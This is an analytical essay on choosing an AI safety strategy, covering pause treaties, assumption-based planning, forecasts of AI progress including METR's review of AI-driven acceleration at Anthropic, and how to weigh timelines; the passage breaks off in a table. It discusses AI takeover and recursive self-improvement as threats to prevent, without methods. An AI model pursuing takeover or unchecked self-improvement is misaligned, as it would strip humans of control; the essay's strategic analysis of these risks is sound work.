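# Choosing an AI Safety Strategy Under Deep Uncertainty: Timelines, Variance, Portfolios, Incentives and Tradeoffs

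## The strategic choice and what makes it uncertain

AI safety strategy is the study of what people should do, and in what order, to prevent the development of advanced artificial intelligence from ending in catastrophe. Writers usually mean either AGI (artificial general intelligence), defined here as AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, or superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Some instead use the term transformative AI for AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Many writers worry most about AI takeover, in which AI systems, not humans, hold lasting control of the world. A war over the technology, or a small group using it to seize power, would also count as failure.

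Nobody makes the choice for the world as a whole. A researcher decides what to work on for the next few years, and a funder decides which organisations to pay. A laboratory (the usual word for a company that trains the largest models) decides what to build, how fast and with what precautions, while a government decides what to forbid and what to sign. It is easy to write a plan that only someone else could carry out. *The Checklist* (2024), by the leader of a technical safety group at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, avoids this by setting out the goals that Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, would have to meet for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. ControlAI, an advocacy group, tries to influence lawmakers instead. By its own count, reprinted in the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 14* in early 2026, the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over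 a year and won the support of 112 for its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation.

All of them think they have to choose quickly. The same newsletter includes policy researcher Miles Brundage's view that governments have already missed the best window for governing AI. He now hopes, at most, to remove 80% of the risk with a fifth of the effort that slower progress would have allowed.

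### What there is to choose from

Most of what these people argue about is covered by seven strategies. The most ambitious is an international pause treaty, under which states would agree to stop training AI systems above some level of capability or computing power and let one another check that they had stopped. Such a treaty would also require equipment. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, have written a paper on the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI progress, as Clark reported in *Import AI 421*.

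Pacing is a milder option, in which laboratories limit the speed of frontier development (work on the most capable systems) without stopping it, for example by delaying a training run until its safeguards work. A single laboratory can do this without anyone's permission, but it loses ground if its rivals don't slow down too.

Transparency and audit rules require developers to publish their safety plans and test results, report accidents and allow outside audits. These rules help outsiders identify unsafe systems, but they do not make any system safe.

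In a nationalised project, the state takes over the leading laboratories or builds one of its own and closes down the competition. That would end the race between domestic companies and might improve security, but it would also give whoever runs the government control of a very powerful technology.

Technical alignment research is the attempt to build AI systems that reliably do what their developers intend, and to determine whether a given system does so. It needs no new laws, but it does need time, money and access to good models. The other strategies partly determine how much of each researchers will have.

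In deterrence by threat of sabotage, one state warns that it will wreck a rival state's AI project, by cyberattack or by bombing the data centres, if the project comes close to giving the rival a decisive advantage. The threat can deter the rival only if the rival believes it and the threatening state can see what the rival is doing.

Resilience means making the world harder to damage, with better-defended software, faster vaccine production and power grids that recover quickly from an attack. The strategy is based on the expectation that people will build and misuse some dangerous AI systems regardless of any agreements.

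A funder can pay for both alignment research and resilience, but some strategies conflict. A government that is building a national AI project to beat China, for example, will have trouble persuading China to pause.

### Six assumptions

*Foundational Beliefs* (2026), an essay that appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong in April, is a complaint about how people choose from this menu. Many strategies, the essayist argues, rely on government to regulate AI or even to nationalise it, and their supporters are picturing an idealised government they would like to have, when they ought to be looking at the one in office. The case in point is the conflict in 2026 between the US Department of War and Anthropic, which in the essayist's view raises serious doubts about whether a plan of that sort can work. A strategy that engages with the world as it is would start from six beliefs:

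1. Timelines are probably short. (A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability.) The essayist borrows the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who gives even odds of AGI by the end of 2029 and of superintelligence by the end of 2030.
2. Many open questions now have answers. AGI will probably come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, under Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, at a time of very low international trust and of populist anger at technology companies.
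3. The future is high variance: China may or may not invade Taiwan, the president may dominate Congress or face a hostile one, and Washington may or may not try to destroy its own leading laboratory.
4. No fixed plan suits all those futures, so the people who care about the outcome need a portfolio, meaning a set of strategies that a community pursues at once and judges by their joint result.
5. Game theory comes first. A plan that would work if everyone adopted it is of little use unless the people with power have a reason to adopt it.
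6. The tradeoffs will be hard, because every feasible plan carries a significant risk of human extinction and the task is to pick the least bad one.

The essay describes the list as a baseline that any serious strategy should meet and that many different strategies could meet, and it doesn't advocate any one of them. That seems right, since a supporter of a pause and a supporter of a national project could both accept the list and still disagree about nearly everything else. The essay is also short and argues mostly by assertion, so whether the six beliefs are true is a separate question from whether they make a sensible checklist.

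### Known odds, estimated odds and disputed odds

Uncertainty about AI comes in several degrees, which call for different treatment. The mildest is risk in the technical sense, where the odds are known. For example, a company that runs tens of thousands of identical chips and has years of failure records knows roughly how many will break next month, so it can order spares without knowing which ones will fail.

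With ordinary uncertainty there is no such record, but people can estimate the odds by methods they broadly accept. One example was the question of which party would control Congress after the November 2026 midterms. Forecasters' estimates differed by some percentage points, but they agreed on what counted as evidence (polls, past midterms, the state of the economy) and on what would settle the question.

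Uncertainty is deep when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into the model, or the value of the possible outcomes. This is the usual definition, and it goes back to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a book on very long-term policy. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a summary by the book's publisher, the American research institute RAND, joins the three parts with "and/or", so a problem with any one of them is enough to make uncertainty deep.

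People disagree about all three when assessing the risk of AI takeover. Researchers do not share a model, since some expect training to produce systems with aims of their own and others think this misunderstands how the systems work. People who accept roughly the same model still disagree on the odds. They also hold different values. *Monday AI Radar 14* describes a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that if only the people alive today matter, it makes sense to build superintelligence quickly even if doing so is likely to cause human extinction. Bostrom does not endorse the premise, but someone who did could agree on every probability with someone who cared mainly about future generations and still want the opposite policy.

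Disagreement about probabilities becomes a problem when a funder needs other people to cooperate. She can always act on her own best guesses, but a treaty needs governments that do not share them, and an argument that assumes a 30% chance of takeover is unlikely to persuade anyone who puts the figure at 1%. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues more generally that under such conditions, expert advice based on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. The policy analyst Edward Quade, quoted by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel in *Deep Uncertainty*, had earlier described uncertainties with known probability distributions as "among the least of our worries", because ignorance about the state of the world and about human behaviour far outweighs them.

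However, we can safely leave much of the uncertainty about AI unresolved. In *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, a talk he gave while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt listed more than a dozen open variables, including the date of AGI, the number of major research groups, whether industry or government would develop it, how open the work would be and what was most likely to cause a catastrophe. He proposed that a variable nobody is trying to change matters only if its value would affect what work people want to do. The date of AGI easily passes this test, because there would be time to train a new generation of researchers if AGI were fifty years away, but not if it were five.

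### Assumption-based planning

The same test, under another name, is the core of a method that RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army had been planning up to thirty years ahead by extrapolating trends into a most likely future. Then the Soviet empire collapsed, and no single future looked very likely. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed starting from what a plan takes for granted, which planners can know. They defined an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's plans, and called it important if its negation would lead to significant changes in those plans.

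Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls such assumptions load-bearing and illustrates the method with a dinner date on a restaurant patio. The planner first lists everything the plan assumes: that the guest is free, that it will not rain, that the car will start. The planner then looks for load-bearing assumptions that are also vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could overturn them before the plan is complete. The guest's presence is load-bearing, for example, but it is more vulnerable on a first date with a stranger than at a birthday dinner with a spouse. Each vulnerable, load-bearing assumption gets a signpost, an observable event chosen in advance as a sign that the assumption is failing, such as a morning forecast of evening rain. Finally, the planner looks for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, such as taking an unreliable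 car to the garage, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as asking in advance whether a neighbour's car is free that day.

The pause treaty is a good test case for AI because it rests on many assumptions. Some, such as which city will host the inspectors, are not load-bearing. The assumption that only a handful of firms can make the most advanced chips is load-bearing, but it would be hard to overturn within two or three years. The table lists four assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

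| The treaty assumes that | What could overturn this | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and Beijing both want it enough to sign and to stay in | War over Taiwan; leaders who expect to gain from speed | Either side breaks off talks on AI | Keep experts from both countries talking | Draft a narrower agreement that other states could sign first |
| Inspectors can detect forbidden training | Methods that need few chips, or chips spread over many sites | Someone trains a frontier-level model outside the large data centres | Fund research on verification | Build up resilience against systems that slip through |
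| It takes effect before the systems it aims to prevent exist | AI progress that outruns diplomacy | AI systems carry out most of a laboratory's research unaided | Settle definitions and thresholds before formal talks begin | Get laboratories to agree on pacing in the meantime |
| Researchers use the time to make AI safer | Lost funding, or a ban so broad that it stops safety work too | A year passes without progress on problems named beforehand | Write research exemptions and a budget into the text | Agree in advance on the terms for resuming training |

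Several of the hedges in the last column are other strategies from the menu, so someone whose whole plan is a treaty already has a reason to want others working on pacing and resilience. Conversely, research on verification is a shaping action for the treaty's supporters and also a cheap hedge for a government that expects no treaty but might be wrong.

Reliable signposts are hard to find for a treaty. Dewar and colleagues require that a signpost be unambiguous and not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead, but a state cheating on a pause would have a strong reason to mislead. Shaping actions have conditions too. Cotton-Barratt advised trying to change a variable only if one can significantly affect it, it significantly affects the chance of a good outcome, and one knows which direction is good. He considered the amount of well-directed safety work a good target and timelines a bad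 one. A pause is an attempt to change timelines, so its supporters need to answer him, presumably by arguing that governments can change timelines even if a researcher can't, and that longer timelines are better.

The method tests existing plans rather than producing new ones, and there is little evidence on how well it works. Dewar reports that applications typically uncover one or two load-bearing assumptions that the planners had not noticed making. In late 2000, his team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed an endless boom, and the market turned before the company had properly considered the alternative. This anecdote is not a controlled comparison. Dewar and colleagues wrote that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method, so they judged it by whether planners found it useful. They also warned that the method reveals less when a plan is tentative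 or ignores limits on resources, which is true of many AI strategies.

### How the six assumptions depend on one another

Treating the essay's list as a plan shows that its six beliefs are not independent, and that the others depend most on short timelines. In assumption-based planning, an assumption counts as vulnerable only if something could overturn it within the planning horizon, so a shorter horizon lets planners safely take more of today's world for granted. The essayist uses short timelines to settle questions in this way. If AGI is two years away, for example, the people now in charge will probably still be in charge when it arrives.

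The essayist's own numbers support this less strongly than they seem to. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AGI arrives before 2028 at one in four, and his forecast reaches even odds only at the end of 2029. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so by this forecast AGI is more likely to arrive after he leaves office than before. The essayist's phrase "during the development of AGI" also covers the time before AGI arrives, when many of the important decisions may well be made. Still, moving the forecast back a year or two would remove one of the main answers on the list.

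The belief in high variance supports the portfolio. One well-chosen plan might be enough if everyone knew that the United States and China would stay at peace and that Congress would cooperate with the president. But a war would end the treaty, and a deadlocked Congress would stop the national project, so the essayist wants several strategies under way at once. This reasoning also assumes that the strategies would not all fail from the same cause, which the essay does not argue for.

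Finally, incentives limit which tradeoffs anyone can make. The essayist's claim that no feasible plan avoids a significant risk of extinction depends on what is feasible, and a plan is feasible only if those with the power to block it choose not to. If the US government, the Chinese government or the AI labs wanted different things, plans that now seem unrealistic would become feasible, perhaps including safer ones.

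If short timelines turned out to be wrong, the effect on the other claims would vary. The claim that many questions have answers would quickly fail, since by 2040 there will be different presidents and quite possibly different leading laboratories. A longer wait would also leave room for more wars and elections, which would strengthen the claim of high variance and, with it, the case for a portfolio. Powerful people would still need a reason to act. The pessimistic claim about tradeoffs might weaken, since there would be more time to make a safer plan feasible.

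## How soon advanced AI may arrive

The first belief on the essayist's list, that timelines are probably short, is a claim about a probability distribution, though people tend to argue about it as if it were about a single year. Someone forecasting AGI assigns a probability to each future year, and perhaps a small one to "never". The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. An 80% interval runs from the year when that cumulative probability reaches 10% to the year when it reaches 90%, so the forecaster sees a 20% chance that the true date falls outside it.

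The probability distribution for when AGI will arrive is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive before today, but a missing idea, a war or a shortage of chips could delay it for decades. The curve therefore rises steeply, peaks early and then trails off to the right. This puts the mode, the single most likely arrival date, earlier than the median, whereas the two would coincide on a symmetrical curve with one peak.

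Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast has an early peak and a long tail. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which a company automates its own AI research and soon afterwards has superintelligence. His forecast, which the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. So 40% of the probability falls in the three years or so before the median, and the next 40% is spread over more than twenty years after it.

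Ord also divides the curve into American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. If no such AI exists by January 2029, the remaining 72 points have to be scaled up to 100, which gives the next term 35/72, or about 49%. The median then moves from 2030 to early 2033, although Kokotajlo has learned only that the AI hasn't arrived yet. With a curve like this, the forecast date should move somewhat later if the early years pass without such AI, even if repeated delays make the forecaster look foolish.

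### Forecasts of what?

Two people's forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive usually can't be compared, because they refer to different events. The table gives some of the forecasts Ord collects, along with his own.

| Forecaster | What is supposed to arrive | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (in January 2025) | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–27 |
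| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns on the job as easily as a human, for any white-collar work | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

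Some of this spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and some comes from differing definitions of advanced AI. A system might beat most experts at most tasks and still fail Patel's test because it can't learn a job the way a new employee does.

One forecaster can also give different dates for different milestones. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It requires much less of AI than matching top experts at everything, so his mid-2028 date is consistent with his 2030 date for the harder milestone.

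### What METR found inside Anthropic

As of late 2026, most of the case for short timelines rests on one investigation. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published the results on 5 November. METR wanted to find out how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from using AI to build AI. If AI does more and more of that work, the process could become recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one with little human help.

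Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put that share at roughly 80%, also with a great deal of uncertainty.

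The most visible support for the doubling comes from an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests into one number. The index is Anthropic's own version of one that Epoch AI maintains. METR found that since October 2025 this number had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and according to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that the results for the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

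METR also saw records of training efficiency, computing power, headcount, code volume and spending on AI agents, as well as internal surveys, and it held about fifteen interviews with key staff. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a company does not necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds, citing its sample size, framing and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to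 such questions.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to estimate the same quantity from the amount of code produced. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not imply an eightfold increase in research. But if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he was right, doubling each researcher's output would less than double progress, because progress also depends on how many experiments the company's computers can run.

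Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a finding of rapid progress could have helped the sale. However, METR takes no payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although the companies give it access to their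 models.

METR listed reasons its estimate might be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like a speed-up. But automating more of the research could increase the pace further. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant and contributed much less on its own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion piece, nevertheless found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

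### The forecasts that followed

Five days later the AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's central figures to estimate that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate. (The index gives a similar figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, its most aggressive. By their estimate, the speed-up came five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

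Their main forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI than only the best human researchers in the world. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

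They reached 2027 in several ways. They extended recent gains in research taste (skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing) in a straight line and got July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, while employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of the group's full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the runs to match a much smaller speed-up in May.

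This agreement is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of these methods draw on data from one company, and some use METR's estimate or the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. An error in the 1.7 figure would therefore affect several of them at once. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 at the high end, and it is not obvious that a company that AI has made 1.2 times as fast is a year away from no longer needing its researchers. Lifland and colleagues admit that they published in a hurry, and they could not determine why their previous model had gone wrong.

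Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, reached a similarly alarming view that autumn, in three days of talks and an interview with Patel. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the interview, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon on the present course, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The six-to-twelve-month figure describes a possibility, not a median forecast.

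Mowshowitz puts the probability of the superhuman researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He is also unimpressed by people who changed their minds in November, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting much the same thing for months. Other forecasters had begun revising their estimates before the METR report. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from earlier in 2026, raised the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, but warned that such guesses were unstable. The milestone is close to the AI Futures Project's, but the date is a year later and the probability is lower.

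### The case against

In his November essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts like these extrapolate from tests that do not resemble real work. His main target is METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, METR's figure rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the best models by the autumn.

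OpenAI and Google have published figures for tasks that their own staff give to AI, and the tasks it can reliably complete are far shorter than benchmark-based estimates. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and *AI 2027* was off by a factor of more than 100. People had expected some gap because METR measures how long its tasks take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster.

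This hundredfold gap may not matter for long, since it is only about seven doublings, and a horizon that doubled every four months would close it in a little over two years. Naam replies that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than that, and that OpenAI's figure fell further behind the forecasts between June and October. His evidence covers only four months at one company, but it does come from actual work.

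METR and Naam could both be right about the present. A researcher can gain a great deal from an assistant that often fails, provided the failures are easy to spot, and METR was told that AI mostly assists. A horizon of 16 minutes is therefore compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's pace. But it is evidence against moving from there to a superhuman researcher in 2027, because nobody would be left to catch the mistakes at that point. The disagreement is about whether AI that speeds up researchers will soon be able to replace them. The AI Futures Project is extrapolating on that question, while Naam points to the slow growth so far.

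The acceleration also has other possible explanations. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only the computing power used for training, so spending on staff, data or experiments might still have played a part. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress for a while without leading to a runaway process. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

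Some forecasters expect a much longer wait than the AI Futures Project does. Erdil's median forecast is 2045, but that is for the full automation of remote work, which includes many jobs besides AI research. AI could take over AI research while still being unable to do some legal or accounting work. Ord also describes 2045 as 20 years away, which dates the forecast to about 2025, well before METR's report and OpenAI's data.

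### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord thinks most people should not join either camp, because well-informed people have looked at the evidence and still disagree by decades. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that these peers are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, but Ord points out that between equals, the other person sees it more clearly half the time. The forecasters also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

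He also notes that the forecasters themselves are unsure. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each drew a probability curve for when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. In Epoch AI's summary of the leading estimates that year, every 80% interval spanned at least fifty years. Surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 produced intervals running from years to centuries, even as the typical forecast shortened by about 30% in a single year.

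Ord argues that a reasonable person's curve should therefore be wide, and he suggests that averaging the three curves from 2023 would be a decent approach. Such an average is a mixture, whose variance equals the average variance of the separate curves plus the variance of their means, so it reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

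The argument's weakest point is its assumption that the forecasters are peers. If some have been consistently more accurate than others, or have inside knowledge of an AI lab, their forecasts should get more weight. Ord also admits that people mean different things by AGI, and disagreement about definitions is no reason to be unsure when any one of those things will happen. The 2023 comparison avoids this problem because all three forecasters answered the same question.

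The November evidence has not settled the disagreement his argument depends on. That same month, competent people examined data from inside the laboratories and revised their views in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project's own range implies a 35% to 65% chance that AI will not outdo top experts before 2028, and METR's central estimate could be far too high or far too low.

Ord's particular numbers look harder to defend. His interval starts at three years, which gives no more than about a 10% chance of transformative AI before 2029. By his own reasoning, he should now give some weight to the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of something similar before 2028 at around 50%. Suppose a planner treats the two milestones as close enough to combine, gives the AI Futures Project a weight of one third and Ord's old curve two thirds, and reads a 5% chance before 2028 off that curve. The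 combined forecast then gives about a 20% chance before 2028, rather than 5%. The far end hardly changes. Even if the AI Futures Project ruled out long delays entirely, the combined 90th percentile would fall at Ord's old 85th, which is still many decades away. The weights are invented, but most reasonable choices would also move the start of the interval closer and leave the interval wide.

### What a planner may assume

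The evidence therefore does not support calling timelines "probably short". A planner may assume a serious chance, between one in ten and one in two, that AI will be able to take over most AI research by the end of 2027, and also a serious chance that this will take more than ten years. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it fails when the crucial events come later. Ord adds that a wide range of possible dates does not entitle a minister to pick the convenient one, and that waiting for the uncertainty to clear would mean waiting until the events had happened. How to divide effort between early and late dates also depends on leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true.

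In the meantime, some developments would help show which forecasts are right. Naam's argument would be much weaker if OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks rose from minutes to days. The 2027 forecasts would look doubtful if Anthropic's index fell back to its old trend, or if AI at Anthropic were still only assisting a year from now. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of the pace, which may reveal some of what it removed from METR's analysis.

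Judging a strategy that aims to slow AI down, such as a pause treaty or pacing, requires separate forecasts with and without a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 assumes that nobody slows development much. Supporters of a pause can use it to estimate roughly when the pause would have to begin, but not when AGI would arrive if they succeeded. An overall forecast, which allows for the chance of a slowdown, can make a pause look less urgent than it is. Suppose the chance of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Somebody judging the pause needs to compare the 60% with the 10%. The 45% is lower than the 60% only because a slowdown might happen, so it is not evidence that a pause is less urgent.

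## Which timelines to plan for

A planner who accepts that AI could take over most AI research next year, or not for decades, still has to decide which of those cases to prepare for. The choice should depend on how much the planner can improve the outcome in each case, as well as on how likely each case is. Suppose a civil servant who advises a technology minister thinks that advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 60% chance of arriving around 2035. If it comes in 2027, she can raise the chance of a good outcome by three percentage points, because the minister listens to her and hardly anyone else is working on the problem. If it comes in 2035, she will have retired, and whatever she does now will add only one point. In expectation, preparing for 2027 adds 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 points, and preparing for 2035 adds 0.6 × 1, or 0.6 points, so she should prepare for 2027 even though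 she thinks 2035 is twice as likely.

Planners should therefore weight each timeline by its probability multiplied by the leverage they would have if it turned out to be true. In a talk on AI strategy, Cotton-Barratt (2017) pointed out that leverage varies from person to person, especially on short timelines, where a few people already hold useful posts and most could do nothing in time. He warned against simply picking the timeline with the highest product, because leverage falls as other people take the best opportunities, and one person may have good opportunities under several timelines.

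### Two kinds of impact

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from January by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, tries to compare leverage across timelines. The note treats the expected value of the future as the chance of avoiding AI takeover multiplied by the value of the future if humanity does avoid it. People can then do good in two ways:

- Takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover
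- Trajectory impact = gain in the value of that future × chance of avoiding takeover

Alignment research mostly has takeover impact. Work to stop a general or a chief executive from using AI to stage a coup mostly has trajectory impact, and it is wasted if AI systems take over anyway. The formulas assume that each project has only one kind of impact. If a project has both, its total impact is slightly larger than the sum of the two formulas, because the gain in value applies to the higher chance of avoiding takeover.

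The usual argument for concentrating on short timelines is that they are more dangerous and fewer people are preparing for them, so there is more risk to reduce. That argument covers only one of the four quantities in the formulas. Taylor and MacAskill try to estimate how all four change with the date on which AI research and development is fully automated, comparing three dates.

If that happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American laboratories will very probably be responsible. Most of the progress that follows will come from better software, which can improve very quickly. Governments will not have adopted much AI or signed any binding agreement about it. People who work on AI safety will be rich from investments in AI companies, but they will not have time to spend most of the money well.

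By the end of 2035, China may have overtaken the United States, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. Officials and businesses will have had years to get used to AI at its current level. By the end of 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to be ahead, and AI will probably take longer to get from automated research to superintelligence.

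The slower pace on longer timelines has two causes. AI will probably automate software research first, and only later chip design and chip production, which take longer to improve. Also, if each advance is hard to make, AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards. Slower progress gives institutions more warning, and they may be able to respond with the help of AI workers that are capable but still under control. Longer timelines also allow more years of research in science and philosophy. However, the world spends longer in a period when people may be able to use AI to make pandemics but not yet to stop them, and authoritarian governments are likely to have more control over the outcome.

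The comparison of possible risk reduction is just as mixed. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, at 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow to between about 2.4 and 7.5 times their current size from 2026 to 2035. But governments and other donors would also have had time to respond to the risk, leaving less for any one person to contribute. The total risk would probably be lower too, which limits how much anyone could reduce it. However, today's models acquire a good understanding of human values from human writing, and a later kind of AI might lack that understanding.

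Which timelines someone should plan for depends on what they can offer. Taylor and MacAskill think that efforts to prevent takeover have the most leverage if AI research is automated in two to ten years. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on the early part of that range, when skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should focus on the later part, because tens of billions of dollars will be hard to spend well until new organisations exist and new researchers have trained. A slow takeoff might also let funders hire thousands of AI researchers.

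People who want to improve the future beyond preventing AI takeover should plan for timelines of more than ten years. Their work is more likely to matter on long timelines because humanity is more likely to have avoided takeover. For example, if the chance of avoiding takeover were 50% in 2027 and 80% in 2045, the same improvement would be worth 1.6 times as much in 2045. But the improvement might be larger or smaller on long timelines. People will understand the problems better by then, but the AI safety community will probably have less influence over the leading projects, particularly if a government runs them or they are in China.

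### How much the future is worth in each scenario

The advice on takeover depends partly on an estimate in the note's appendix. The authors assume that nearly all the expected value of the future lies in the chance of a "near-best" future, and they each estimated the probabilities of four things such a future requires. Each probability is conditional on avoiding AI takeover and on meeting the requirements in the rows above it. The table lists Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

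| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Empowering enough people with good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
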